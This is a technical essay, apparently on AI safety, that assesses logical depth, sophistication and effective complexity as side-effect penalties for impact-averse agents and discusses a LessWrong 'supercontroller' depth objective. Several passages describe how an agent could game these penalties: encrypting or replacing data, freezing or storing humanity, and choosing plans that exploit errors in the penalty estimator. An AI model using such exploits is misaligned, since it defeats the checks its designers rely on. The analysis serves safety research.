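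Relative depth suggests another deviation measure, the depth of the baseline relative to the actual state, D_b(s′|s). This is the time the fastest plausible program needs to turn the actual world into the world as it would have been, excluding time spent copying and printing. It is the depth analogue of K(before|after). After a library fire, the program can copy everything that survived, so the history of the rest of the world no longer obscures the loss of the books. The measure also doesn't require dividing the world into separate objects.

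Relative depth depends on which structure the agent has destroyed. Bennett observes that if pseudorandom choices had replaced all the accidents of the Earth's history, the resulting world would have about the same depth as ours. Ordinary depth would therefore barely change if the agent swapped our world for that one. Relative depth would register the swap, because neither world can be quickly computed from the other.

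The table compares the options on the assumption that the novel is deep even relative to everything that would be left. This is as unproved as the claim that the novel is deep in the ordinary sense.

| Change | Lost depth, whole world | Lost depth, each object scored separately | Depth of the baseline relative to the actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vase shattered | none | none | none |
| 2. Deck reshuffled | none | none | none |
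| 3. Air stirred, positions to 1 nm | none | none | none |
| 4. Text to random bits | almost none | full | full |
| 5. Text to zeros | almost none | full | full |
| 6. Text encrypted, key kept or erased | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| 7. Text replaced | almost none | none | full |
| Spare copy deleted | almost none | full | almost none |
| One-time pad erased | almost none | none | full |
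| Last bacterium in a pan killed | almost none | full | almost none |

Relative depth still gives the wrong answer for the vase and for the erased 256-bit key, since a plausible program can include the key. Its logarithm also rises too slowly with the amount of damage. If rebuilding one library takes 10^20 steps, the base-2 logarithm of its relative depth is about 66. If a thousand such libraries burn at once, the logarithm is at most about 76.

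The record of the world must also be imprecise, because with an exact record a step across the room would count as the loss of something deep. A short program could restore the baseline by running the laws of physics backwards and then forwards again, but it would be slow. Any quick program would have to list the positions of about 10^27 molecules.

### Valuable but shallow

Bennett offered depth as a measure of value as well as organisation. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes him as writing, "We propose depth as a formal measure of value." Doty and Moser, in *Feasible Depth*, likewise describe an object's depth as its value or useful information content. If depth were a measure of value, penalising lost depth would penalise lost value.

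A secret key is the simplest counterexample. It consists of random bits, so it is shallow, but it may be the only way to open an archive or spend a fortune. The list of treatment assignments in a medical trial is another. Suppose a coin toss assigned each of 1,000 patients to the drug or the placebo. If the agent erases the list, nobody can interpret years of measurements, but the agent has destroyed only 1,000 shallow bits. Relative depth doesn't help, because a program that contains the list can restore it quickly by printing it.

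Chaitin's omega is the probability that a universal computer halts when coin tosses supply its program. Its first n bits are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. A table listing those answers directly contains the same knowledge but is exponentially longer. According to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, the table is deep, but omega is shallow and random because extracting the answers from it takes so long. A penalty for lost depth would therefore discourage an agent from destroying the table but not from overwriting omega with coin tosses.

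A penalty on lost depth would also fail to protect an ideally compressed archive. The shortest program for a deep object is almost incompressible, and therefore shallow, so an agent could erase it without a penalty even if no other copy of the object existed. Ordinary compressed files are safer because they decompress quickly, which by the slow growth law means they are nearly as deep as the originals.

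### A proposal to maximise relative depth

The closest published proposal to a depth penalty appeared in 2014 in two posts by one author on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* imagines a "supercontroller", a machine powerful enough to optimise any function of what it perceives. The author wanted a function that would preserve human history and let it continue. Let h be a description of humanity today and u the state of the universe at some future time. The controller would maximise

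D(u/h) / D(u),

where D(u/h) is the depth of u relative to h. The author put D(u) in the denominator so that the controller would gain nothing by turning people into faster computers. He or she conceded that the formula might lead to "unnecessary militancy against extra-terrestrial life", because it lowers the score for any computation that doesn't draw on human history.

In fact the formula does the opposite of what was intended. If a future has nothing to do with humanity, knowing h doesn't help to compute it, so D(u/h) equals D(u) and the ratio is 1. If the future continues human history, a program can save time by starting from h, so the ratio is lower.

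A commenter found a way to raise the ratio even further with a one-time pad. The encrypted form of a deep message is shallow on its own but deep relative to the pad. A controller could use random details in h as its pad and hide the results of a vast computation in slight changes to human bodies or artefacts. D(u) would stay low while D(u/h) became enormous. The author replied that a pad is shallow noise whereas h is deep, and that knowing a random string should hardly affect the depth of anything. Bennett's XOR example contradicts the second claim. The first doesn't rule out this trick, because a deep h can still contain much random detail, such as the evolutionary accidents in a genome. The author accepted that something was seriously wrong with the formula.

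*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* therefore proposes maximising

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h).

With this formula, the one-time pad lowers the score. The author compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life continues, perhaps faster than today. In the other, crystals cover the Earth and produce grey goo, a mass of self-replicating machines. Suppose D(h) is 10^30 steps and both futures have a depth of 3 × 10^30. A program can reach the human future from h in 2 × 10^30 steps, so g is 10^30. Knowing h doesn't help to compute the crystals, so g is 0 for that future.

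However, g doesn't favour a future in which people go on living. In the discussion of the first post, the author estimated that D(u/h) lies roughly between D(u) − D(h) and D(u), so g can't be much higher than D(h), however long human history continues. A universe containing only a vault with a copy of h would reach that limit, because D(u) would be 10^30 and D(u/h) almost nothing.

Several comments suggest that the controller could satisfy the penalty by storing humanity instead of letting people live. One commenter asked why it wouldn't scan everyone's brain, store the data on a hard drive and kill the people. The author answered that starting again without the stored data would waste humanity's progress, and that storing people safely for later would still count as maintaining human existence, much like freezing the ill until a cure exists. Another commenter suggested that the controller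 could put people in stasis pods and heat up the moon to raise D(u). The author replied, correctly, that heat adds entropy rather than depth, but conceded that the controller could freeze humanity and make fractal grey goo instead. By the author's estimate, D(u/h) would then be about D(u) − D(h), which gives g its maximum value.

The difference between two depths also depends on the choice of computer. Suppose one future has D(u) = 100 and D(u/h) = 40, and another has D(u) = 200 and D(u/h) = 150. The differences are 60 and 50, so the first future scores higher. On a computer where each running time is squared, the differences become 8,400 and 17,500, so the second future scores higher.

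### The other objections to the proposal

One commenter predicted that the controller would apply something like key stretching to h and tile the universe with the result. Key stretching protects passwords by scrambling them many times, so that each guess takes longer. The resulting universe would be much easier to compute with h than without it, but nothing human would be left. The author questioned whether the output would be random and noted that tiling adds no depth. Repeating the scramble doesn't help the controller, since each round adds about the same time to D(u) and D(u/h). But one reversible scramble is enough, because an encrypted copy of h is about as deep as h and quick to compute from it, so it too gives g its maximum value.

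Another commenter suspected that irrelevant microscopic properties such as temperature would dominate g, as they dominate entropy. This is less of a problem for depth, because the random motion of molecules at equilibrium is shallow. The same commenter also argued that physics and human brains are inefficient computers, so the quickest route to a future state would probably bypass both. The author replied that h would include the features that matter, and that depth could be defined on a computer that simulates physics, leaving no shortcut. Such a computer might rule out shortcuts around physics but not around brains, and the author was content for people to run on more efficient hardware.

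The most damaging question was why the controller shouldn't protect h directly. The author replied that nobody may be able to specify what is essential about humanity, but that it is easier to describe everything that might be relevant and include it all in h. The commenter pointed out that a designer with that description could just as well tell the machine not to let any of it cease to exist. The commenter granted that g avoids having to define "cease to exist". But g is a poor substitute for a definition, because an encrypted copy that nobody can read still counts as existing.

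Someone would also have to supply h before switching the machine on, and another commenter doubted that anyone could be certain h included everything important. The author hoped to correct omissions later if the machine gained power slowly, but the commenter asked what people would check h against, since they would have no better version.

The author described g as impossible to compute, but hoped it would guide the search for workable approximations. In a preprint on computational ethics, Zenil similarly argues that uncomputable frameworks can give a general direction while constrained versions guide immediate decisions. When a commenter asked for a toy model in which one could prove that the objective preserves anything, the author agreed that the idea needed one. Neither post provides such a proof or tests the objective on an agent.

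### Penalising losses instead

An impact-averse agent would do an ordinary task and be penalised for any depth it destroyed. It would gain nothing by creating more depth, so the most alarming objections to maximising depth don't apply. One commenter imagined that people might produce the most depth when in pain, which would lead a controller that maximised depth to create many humans and torture them. A penalty on lost depth gives the agent no reason to do this, to fill space with fractal machinery or to attack aliens. The question of why not to protect h directly doesn't arise either, because the agent compares the world with a baseline instead of a description of humanity.

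Small harms remain a problem for a penalty on lost depth. A commenter asked how the original objective could correctly rank a future in which someone stubs a toe below one in which nobody does. The author answered that humanity survives while people stub their toes. That is a fair reply if the aim is only to prevent extinction, but a penalty for side effects ought to cover injuries too, and a broken leg barely reduces a person's depth.

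A penalty on ordinary lost depth would still be almost zero if the agent froze everyone, because the frozen bodies are evidence of the same long history. Relative depth does better if the baseline is inaction, because that baseline includes everything people would have gone on to do, and a program would have to simulate their lives to reconstruct it.

For the same reason, relative depth may penalise harmless influence. If a chance remark by the agent leads someone to change careers, the baseline soon contains conversations and writings that the actual world lacks, and these may be deep relative to the actual world. Almost anything the agent does around people could have such effects, so every action might incur a similarly large penalty. This would be another case of chaotic permissiveness, involving human lives instead of air molecules.

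## Effective complexity and sophistication: regularities without the noise

Logical depth distinguishes a novel from noise by the running time of the short programs that produce them. Effective complexity and sophistication use program length instead. Kolmogorov complexity also measures program length, but it is highest for noise. To avoid this, effective complexity and sophistication describe an object in two parts, first its regularities and then the remaining random detail, and count only the length of the first part.

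### Descriptions in two parts

A model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. We can describe x by giving a program that lists the members of S, which takes K(S) bits, and then the position of x in that list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. Together the two parts make a program for x, so their total length can't be much below K(x).

Suppose x is a string of a million bits that repeats 01, except that 1,000 bits at random positions are flipped. The table compares four models of x. The sizes of the two smallest models are rough guesses because they depend on the computer.

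| Model S | K(S) in bits | log₂\|S\| in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every string of a million bits | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| The pattern with 1,000 errors anywhere | 300 | 11,400 | 11,700 |
| The same, but with the errors in the first half fixed | 6,000 | 5,700 | 11,700 |
| x alone | 11,700 | 0 | 11,700 |

The first model leaves out the pattern, so its total description is far too long. The other three give a description about as short as the shortest program for x, but the third model includes half of the random errors and the fourth includes all of them. The second contains only the pattern, the length and the number of errors, so it is the smallest model that still gives a near-shortest description.

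### Sophistication

The sophistication of x is the size of that smallest model:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The slack c is the number of bits by which the two-part description may exceed K(x). In the example, the sophistication is about 300 bits. Kolmogorov drew attention to sophistication in the 1970s. Bédard credits the name to Moshe Koppel, who defined the quantity with programs instead of sets.

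A string of zeros has low sophistication because the model that contains only that string has a very short description. Noise has low sophistication too, because its model is the set of all strings of the same length, which a program can list if it knows the length. *Meaningful Information* explains that when models are programs instead of sets, the model of a random string is a program that just copies its input. But at every length, some strings have a smallest good model about as long as the string itself.

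The program for S has to halt once it has listed every member. Aaronson and colleagues point out that without this rule no string would be sophisticated. A short program could run all programs of up to K(x) bits in parallel and list whatever they output. The list would include x and have fewer than 2^(K(x)+1) members, so it would give a near-shortest description of x. The rule excludes this program because it has no way to determine when the list is complete, since programs that are still running might add to it.

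### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity in the 1990s. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned the idea into an exact definition. They imagine a scientist who has one observation x and wants a theory of the process behind it. The theory is a probability distribution E over strings. A good theory is simple, so K(E) is small, and it leaves little to chance, so its Shannon entropy H(E) is small. The sum K(E) + H(E) is the total information of E. The effective complexity of x is then

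EC(x) = min { K(E) : E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)) and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }.

The first condition requires x to be a typical outcome of E, and δ sets how strictly. Without it, a distribution that nearly always produces zeros would count as a good theory of a novel, because it has a short program and almost no entropy, even though it gives the novel almost no chance of appearing. The second condition is the same as for sophistication, with Δ as the slack and entropy in place of log₂|S|.

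The two measures are interchangeable for most purposes. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) note in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that the measures agree to within order log n for a string of n bits, if the slack may also vary by that much. The novel in the test changes is 8 million bits long, so log₂ n is only about 23.

Effective complexity is distinctive because an observer may add constraints on which distributions count. In one example from Ay and colleagues, a scientist looks for theories of the present state of the universe. She finds it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, is about 1/137, so she accepts only theories under which that value is expected. A colleague who regards the value as an accident accepts more theories, so he will tend to find a lower effective complexity for the same universe. Constraints can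 also express background knowledge, such as the temperature of a gas. Adding a constraint can never lower effective complexity, because it only removes candidate distributions.

The designer of an impact-averse agent could protect a novel stored on a disk with a constraint that allows only distributions that produce the novel's exact wording. The disk's effective complexity would then include the whole text. But the designer would have to know beforehand that the wording matters, and the measure was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

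Gell-Mann and Lloyd thought constraints were essential. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2010) quotes their warning: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" This is not literally true, since strings with high effective complexity exist, but it holds for nearly every long output of a stationary process, a random process whose statistics stay the same over time. If Δ is any fixed fraction of the output's length n, the effective complexity of such an output is at most about log n once n is large enough.

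One kind of model is enough to prove this for every stationary process, namely the set of all strings of length n that Lempel-Ziv compression shrinks below a certain size. Listing them requires only the compression method, the length and the size limit. So a long enough sample would count as simple even if its source followed the full statistics of English, because the model would not need to include any vocabulary or grammar.

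### Scoring the test changes

The obvious deviation measure is the loss of sophistication, max(soph_c(s′) − soph_c(s), 0). To score the changes to the text, suppose that the novel's smallest good model takes 500,000 of its 2 million bits. The model would contain the vocabulary, grammar, character names and whatever else shortens the description. The other 1.5 million bits would pick out this text from all the texts that fit the model.

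Overwriting the novel with random bits and overwriting it with zeros then count as the same loss of 500,000 bits, since both results have almost no sophistication. Overwriting a file of unwanted noise counts as no loss, and so does reshuffling the deck, because the model is "any order of these 52 cards" before and after.

Stirring the air also counts as no damage, even if the record includes every molecule. If the molecules are randomly arranged, the smallest good model describes the temperature, the pressure and little else, and the exact arrangement belongs to the second part of the description. Aaronson and colleagues consider this the main attraction of sophistication. Other measures require someone to choose which details to smooth away, whereas sophistication leaves out whatever the smallest good model omits. It would therefore give an impact-averse agent a way to coarse-grain the air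 without losing the letters of a novel.

The failures are the same as for logical depth. Random cracks are incidental detail, which the measure ignores, so shattering the vase doesn't count as damage. Encryption hardly changes sophistication either, whether or not the agent keeps the key. *Algorithmic statistics* proves that if a program F halts on every input, applying it to an object makes the object's model larger by at most about K(F). Here F consists of a 256-bit key and a short encryption routine. Applying the same bound to decryption shows that encryption can't make the model much smaller either. Replacing the novel with an equally sophisticated one also doesn't count as damage, because the measure uses only the size of the model.

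### Comparing the models instead of their sizes

A possible repair, which is a new suggestion and not a published proposal, is to compare the models themselves. Let S′ be the smallest good model of the baseline and S the smallest good model of the actual state. The penalty would be

d = K(S′|S),

the number of bits it takes to describe the old regularities given the new ones. Suppose that the second novel also has a model of 500,000 bits, and that 300,000 of these describe the English language and are common to both books. Replacing the first novel with the second then costs 200,000 bits.

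| Change | Lost sophistication (bits) | K(S′\|S) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vase shattered | none | near 0 |
| 2. Deck reshuffled | none | near 0 |
| 3. Air stirred, recorded molecule by molecule | none | near 0 |
| 4. Text to random bits | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 5. Text to zeros | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 6. Text encrypted, key kept or erased | almost none | near 0 |
| 7. Text replaced | none | 200,000 |
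| Unwanted noise overwritten with new noise | none | near 0 |

This improves on K(before|after), which also registers the replacement but penalises the agent for every stirred molecule and every bit of lost noise. Like K(before|after), this measure doesn't penalise the vase or the erased key, and for the same reasons.

The repair also protects only what is in the model. An agent could overwrite the novel with another text picked at random from S′, which would have the same vocabulary, grammar, names and style. The model would not change, so the penalty would be about zero, even though the author's 1.5 million bits of particular choices would be lost.

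A more technical difficulty is that the smallest good model need not describe anything a reader would recognise. Antunes and colleagues explain that one can compute a nearly smallest good model of x from the leading digits of the number of programs of a certain length that halt. A computer can list all strings of up to a given complexity in the order it finds them. The digits of the total divide this list into blocks, and the block that contains x can serve as its model. Two unrelated novels of equal complexity could fall into the same block. With that block as the model of both, K(S′|S) would be zero and the replacement would again go unnoticed. However, *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) proves that some smallest models carry a substantial amount of information unrelated to which programs halt.

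*Algorithmic statistics* describes a way to exclude the unnatural models. A model S of x is strong if a short program that halts on every input can compute S from x. This is nearly equivalent to S being a macrostate of a simple coarse-graining, meaning one class in a division of strings into classes that a short program can define. If x has a strong model that is also a smallest good one, a short program that always halts can compute that model from any other good model of x. Such a model is therefore essentially unique, as the repair requires.

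However, some strings have no strong model of the right size. One theorem implies that there are strings of 9 million bits, with a complexity of about 6 million bits, whose smallest good model takes 3 million bits, but the only strong model that fits equally well is about as complex as the string itself. For these strings, K(S′|S) with strong models would count the noise as well as the structure.

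### What a simple program can produce

All these scores rest on the assumption that the novel has a large model. Aaronson and colleagues argue against it by showing that the output of a short probabilistic program almost always has low sophistication, however elaborate it looks.

1. Let G be a short program that tosses coins, always halts and outputs a string of n bits. Suppose it has output x, and that the chance of this was about 2^(−k).
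2. Let S be the set of all strings that G outputs with about the same chance as x, say to within a factor of two.
3. A program can list S if it has G, n and k. It runs G on every possible sequence of coin tosses, adds up the chance of each output and keeps those with the right chance. Since n and k are just two numbers, K(S) exceeds the length of G by only about log n bits, up to a constant factor.
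4. The chances add up to at most 1, so S can't have many more than 2^k members. The position of x in the list therefore takes about k bits.
5. Few outputs have a much shorter description. The chance that K(x) is more than c bits below k is at most 2^(−c). The two-part description of x, at K(S) + k bits, therefore almost never exceeds K(x) by much more than K(S) + c.

So even if the slack is only slightly larger than the length of G, the sophistication of x is almost certainly at most the length of G plus a term of order log n. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that sophistication never becomes large in physical systems such as mixing coffee and cream.

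Allowing G to run forever on some sequences of tosses doesn't help. Call a string α-simple if it is typical, to within α bits, of some model of at most α bits. According to *Algorithmic statistics*, the chance that a random process outputs an n-bit string that is not α-simple is at most 2^(−α) times a power of n and a constant that depends on the process. Leonid Levin's explanation is that strings that are not α-simple contain a great deal of information about the sequence that records which programs halt, and coin tosses are very unlikely to supply much information about any particular sequence.

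For an impact-averse agent, the relevant program is the one that generates the world. Suppose the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe fit into 10,000 bits, and random quantum events act as the coin tosses. The present state of the world is then one output of this program, and almost certainly has a sophistication of not much more than 10,000 bits. If the laws are deterministic instead, then the laws, the initial state and the date are enough to compute the present, so K is small for the whole world, and sophistication can't be much larger than K.

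The novel's vocabulary and grammar therefore don't belong in its smallest model after all. Both English and the book's plot are products of countless historical accidents. A model of little more than 10,000 bits can contain every text that was as likely as this novel to end up on that disk. Everything that distinguishes the novel from those other texts then counts as random detail, along with the positions of air molecules.

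The estimate of 500,000 bits must be wrong if the world has simple laws and a simple initial state. Erasing the novel would count as a loss of at most about 10,000 bits, plus the bits needed to specify which disk to look at. If the agent measures the world as a whole, even burning every library on Earth would count as a loss of at most about 10,000 bits, because the world has no more sophistication than that to lose. Comparing models doesn't raise this limit, since K(S′|S) can't exceed K(S′) by more than a constant.

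The argument relies on a program that runs through every possible history of the world. Aaronson and colleagues note that the argument fails if the programs that list S and pick out x have limited computing time. Requiring strong models also avoids the argument. Antunes and colleagues report that some random experiments have a non-negligible chance of producing strings whose smallest strong models are large, but nobody has shown that a novel is such a string.

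### The choice of slack

Sophistication also depends on c, sometimes to an extreme degree. In the example of the repeated pattern, c hardly matters: the sophistication stays near 300 bits until the slack approaches a million. But Antunes and colleagues prove that there is a constant e such that, for every large c, infinitely many strings x satisfy

soph_c(x) − soph_{c + e log c}(x) ≥ ¾|x|,

where |x| is the length of x. For a file of 8 million bits with this property, a slightly larger slack would lower the sophistication by 6 million bits. Two designers who chose almost the same c could then disagree completely about how much damage it does to erase the file.

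Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed a version that doesn't require anyone to choose c. Coarse sophistication adds the slack to the result and takes the minimum:

csoph(x) = min_c { c + soph_c(x) }.

A larger slack is now worthwhile only if it shrinks the model by more bits than it adds. This also limits how large the measure can be. Ay and colleagues prove, for the corresponding version of effective complexity, that no string of n bits scores much more than n/2. If K(x) is below n/2, the model that contains only x takes K(x) bits to describe and needs almost no slack. If K(x) is above n/2, the set of all n-bit strings is a model that takes very few bits to describe and needs a slack of only n − K(x).

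Antunes and colleagues mention the objection that coarse sophistication can still change drastically if each bit of slack counts for slightly more or less than a bit of the model. Coarse sophistication therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of slack with an arbitrary choice of how to weight it. The argument about simple programs also applies to coarse sophistication, because the model in that argument is small and needs little slack.

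### Sophistication as depth in other units

Sophistication and logical depth look like different ideas, since one is a length and the other a time. Ay and colleagues found a sharp connection between them. Let C(x) be the plain Kolmogorov complexity of x, a variant of K in which programs don't have to mark where they end. Let depth_z(x) be the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most z bits longer than the shortest. Then there is a constant ω such that, for every increasing computable function f and for most strings x,

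if EC(x) > K(C(x)) + K(z) + K(f) + ω, then depth_z(x) > f(C(x)),

provided that the slack Δ is large enough to cover z, K(z), K(f) and a constant.

K(C(x)) is the number of bits needed to write down C(x). If C(x) is 2 million, this is about 21 bits plus a few to mark the end. The function f can grow extremely fast and still have a short program. For example, f(n) could be a tower of powers, n^n^n and so on, with n levels. A string whose effective complexity is even slightly above the threshold therefore takes an enormous number of steps to compute from any near-shortest program. Below the threshold, depth can be as low as possible. Random strings, for example, fall just short of the threshold and are shallow.

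The proof again works by finding a model with a short description. Suppose that some program at most z bits longer than the shortest one outputs x within f(C(x)) steps. Take the set of all strings that programs of at most C(x) + z bits output within that time. A program can list this set by running each candidate for that many steps, so describing the set takes little more than C(x), z and f. The set has fewer than 2^(C(x)+z+1) members, so picking out x takes about C(x) + z bits. The set is therefore a good model of x, and its description is short, so the effective complexity of x is low.

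No physical process runs for anything like that many steps, and by the slow growth law a shorter process is very unlikely to produce something so deep. So almost everything that exists must have an effective complexity below the threshold. This separately supports the conclusion about simple programs, without assuming how many bits it takes to describe the laws of physics.

Antunes and colleagues extend the connection to a near-equivalence. They convert running times into lengths with the Busy Beaver function BB(n), the longest time that any program of up to n bits runs before it halts. BB grows faster than any computable function. Its inverse, bb(t), is the length of the shortest program that halts after t or more steps. With depth^bb_c(x) = bb(depth_c(x)), there is a constant e such that, for all c and all x that are long enough,

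depth^bb_{c + e log|x|}(x) ≤ soph_c(x) + e log|x|

soph_{c + e log|x|}(x) ≤ depth^bb_c(x) + e log|x|.

So sophistication and depth are the same measure in different units, up to logarithmic terms in the value and in the slack. One half of the proof is short. When sophistication is defined with programs, the model is a program that halts on every input, so one can compute the longest time it takes on any input of a given length. A program barely longer than the model can therefore run for at least as long as the model takes to produce x, which limits the depth of x.

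The equivalence explains why lost depth and lost sophistication give the same result on all seven test changes. It also gives a reason to prefer depth, because the Busy Beaver scale is far too coarse for anything physics can produce. Suppose an agent's action lowers an object's depth from 10^30 steps to 10^7. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the loss is about 76. On the Busy Beaver scale, a program that counts to 10^30 needs at most about a hundred bits more than one that counts to 10^7, since it only has to contain a longer number. For a file of 8 million bits, this difference can be smaller than the theorem's error terms. Penalising lost sophistication therefore amounts to penalising lost depth on a scale where every real object scores almost zero.

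Depth and sophistication can differ when measured relative to what is left after the damage. Bédard shows that, on the Busy Beaver scale, the depth of a pair of strings is the larger of the first string's depth and the second string's depth relative to the first. Sophistication does not follow this rule. His counterexample uses antistochastic strings, whose only small models just fix some of the bits. For example, such a string with a length of 8 million bits and a complexity of 6 million could be split across two disks, with the first 5 million bits on one and the other 3 million on the second. The whole string has a sophistication of about 6 million bits, but the first piece alone is random and has almost none. If an agent erases the second disk, the sophistication of the lost piece relative to the surviving one is only about 1 million bits, while its relative depth, in Busy Beaver units,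 is the full 6 million.

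## Estimating depth and effective complexity in practice

A penalty for lost depth or sophistication requires measuring them, but no algorithm can calculate either exactly because both depend on K. Approximations exist, but an agent that tries to keep its penalty low will tend to find their errors.

### What an algorithm can find out

*Algorithmic Information Theory* gives a short proof that K is incomputable. Suppose a program P could calculate K(x) for every string x. Another program V could then use P to find and output the first string, in order of length, whose complexity exceeds V's own length. But V outputs that string, so the string's complexity can't exceed V's length. For a similar reason, nobody can prove that a particular string has a very high K. A short program that searched for such a proof and printed the string would be a short description of the string.

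However, an algorithm can approach K from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes one that runs every program up to slightly longer than x for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has output x. As t grows, this length falls until it equals K(x), but there is no general way to tell when that has happened, and for any t, the estimate is still far too high for infinitely many strings. A file compressor is a fast, crude version of this search. It gives an upper limit on K for the baseline and another for the actual state, but a penalty needs the difference between the two K values, and the upper limits give little information about that difference.

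Depth is harder to estimate because it depends on slow programs, which finish last. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, prove that any upper limit on the running times of shortest programs grows faster than every computable function. Anyone who could calculate such a limit could find K by running all the candidate programs for that long. A search through all programs can only revise its estimate of depth upwards, because programs that finish later are slower. A practical search tries very few programs and can go wrong in both directions. It may miss a much shorter program that runs slowly, which would make the object deeper than it seems, or an equally short one that runs fast, which would make it shallower.

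Aaronson and colleagues point out that estimating sophistication requires searching at once for a model and for the shortest way to pick out x with its help. Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, compare the problem to a jigsaw puzzle, where sorting the pieces by colour helps but sorting them by shape creates order that the player later has to undo. They show that as a search finds shorter two-part descriptions, the models in them can alternate between good and bad. The models are sure to improve steadily only if each comes with its own shortest description, which no algorithm can guarantee. An estimate can therefore get the total length nearly right but the size of the model, which is the sophistication, badly wrong.

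These errors matter more for an agent than for a scientist, because the agent selects for them. Suppose 1,000 plans earn the same reward and do the same damage, and each estimated penalty has an independent, normally distributed error. The agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which will be too low by 3.2 standard deviations on average. A capable agent could also work out which kinds of damage the estimator misses.

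An agent can easily produce data that violate the assumption behind the usual defence of compressors. Vitányi considers compressors reasonable for natural data because he assumes that such data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no mathematical constructs like the digits of π. Encrypting the novel with a 256-bit key adds only a few thousand bits to its K of about 2 million, but a compressor can't shrink the result and returns an estimate of 8 million.

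Vitányi also reports a computable approximation for data from a restricted class of sources. The chance that its error exceeds k bits falls exponentially with k. The work doesn't give concrete classes for real data, though, and a class covering everything a capable agent might write would have to be very broad.

### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues knew of no efficient way to approximate depth or sophistication, even when the definitions limit computing time. They instead tracked the mixing of coffee and cream using apparent complexity, which is the Kolmogorov complexity of a smoothed version of the state, estimated with a file compressor. The researchers choose in advance which details to smooth away.

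One simulation of cream mixing into coffee represents the cup as a square grid, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half at the start. The simulation was run with two different mixing rules.

- In the interacting model, each cell holds one particle. At each step, the program picks one pair of neighbouring particles of different kinds and swaps them.
- In the non-interacting model, a cell can hold any number of cream particles, and the coffee is just a background. At each step, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction.

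To smooth the grid, they replaced each cell's value with the average over a g × g square of cells around it, choosing the grain size g by experiment. They then sorted the averages into three classes: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They estimated complexity as the size of this smoothed grid after compression with the program gzip, and entropy as the compressed size of the original grid.

With both rules, entropy rose over time, while complexity rose and then fell. As the grid got larger, the maximum entropy grew in proportion to the number of cells (a quadratic fit in the side length gave r² = 0.9999). The peak in complexity grew only in proportion to the side length (r² of about 0.98 and 0.97 for the two rules). The time to reach that peak grew roughly with the number of cells. Other compressors gave similar curves.

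Part of this result was an artefact. Where the cup fades gradually from cream to coffee, some row of cells lies on the border between two classes, and tiny fluctuations push its cells to either side. The compressor then has to record a ragged line that isn't really there. Aaronson and colleagues corrected for this by using seven classes instead of three and changing each cell to the most common class in its row if it was at most one class away. The interacting model's curve still had a peak, but the non-interacting model's curve became nearly flat.

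A proof supports the correction. Suppose that the grid's edges wrap around. In the non-interacting model, the expected number of cream particles in a cell then depends only on its row and the time, and is never more than 1. Divide the grid into squares of L × L cells and colour each in one of G shades. The chance that a square's count differs from its expected value by more than L²/G is below

2 exp(−L² / 3G²).

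If L is large enough, every square is probably within one shade of its expected colour. A program can then calculate the corrected picture from the side length n and the time t, so the picture's complexity is at most about log n + log t bits. With ten shades and a side of 100 cells, however, L would have to exceed about 55, more than half the width of the grid. The proof therefore applies to cups much larger than the 100-cell-wide ones in the published pictures.

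Nobody has proved that the interacting model becomes complex. Compression gives only an upper bound on complexity, and a proof would need a lower bound.

The researchers also tried to estimate sophistication more directly, with an algorithm called OSCR (optimal symbol compression ratio). It builds a codebook of recurring symbols and uses it to encode the data, aiming to minimise the combined size of the codebook and the encoded data. The size of the codebook is the estimate of sophistication. On the coffee data, the results were noisy and showed no trend in entropy or complexity, perhaps because the algorithm does not account for the grid's two dimensions. Another attempt stored the smoothed grid and a list of its differences from the original, but the way the program recorded those differences introduced artefacts.

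### Protecting half-mixed coffee

Apparent complexity peaks when the coffee is half mixed, a state that nobody wants to preserve. Suppose an agent stirring the coffee is penalized for any loss of apparent complexity relative to a stepwise inaction baseline. If it stirs gently, it is penalized for every stir after the peak, because each one removes swirls that would otherwise have lasted a little longer. If it mixes the whole cup in a single action, it receives almost no penalty, because the separate layers and the uniform mixture are both simple, even though this destroys the original layers just as thoroughly. And if the peak keeps growing with the side length of the grid, a large enough tank of half-mixed liquid would have higher apparent complexity than any given novel.

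The same smoothing gives poor results for text. In the usual eight-bit code, slightly under half of a novel's bits are ones, so nearly all averages over a few hundred bits fall into the middle of three classes, as they do for random noise. On a blank disk they all fall into the lowest class. All three smoothed records are uniform and compress to almost nothing, so the agent could overwrite the novel with noise or zeros without penalty. Without any smoothing, noise scores highest. Aaronson and colleagues defend averaging over neighbouring cells by arguing that physical interactions are local and that people observe large features more easily than small ones. That is a good reason to average over liquids, but people do observe letters, even though they are small.

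The method needs only a picture of the current state, a grain size and a set of classes, and it takes one pass of averaging and one of compression. But Shalizi calls running data through gzip to estimate its entropy rate "an absolutely horrible idea", because other estimators are faster and converge on the right value with less data. Aaronson and colleagues answer that their simulations ran in reasonable time and gave consistent results. This debate is about accuracy on data that nobody has tampered with, whereas an agent could evade the measure by doing damage at scales smaller than the grain, or by replacing a complex scene with large random blotches, which survive the averaging and compress badly.

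### Timing the decompression

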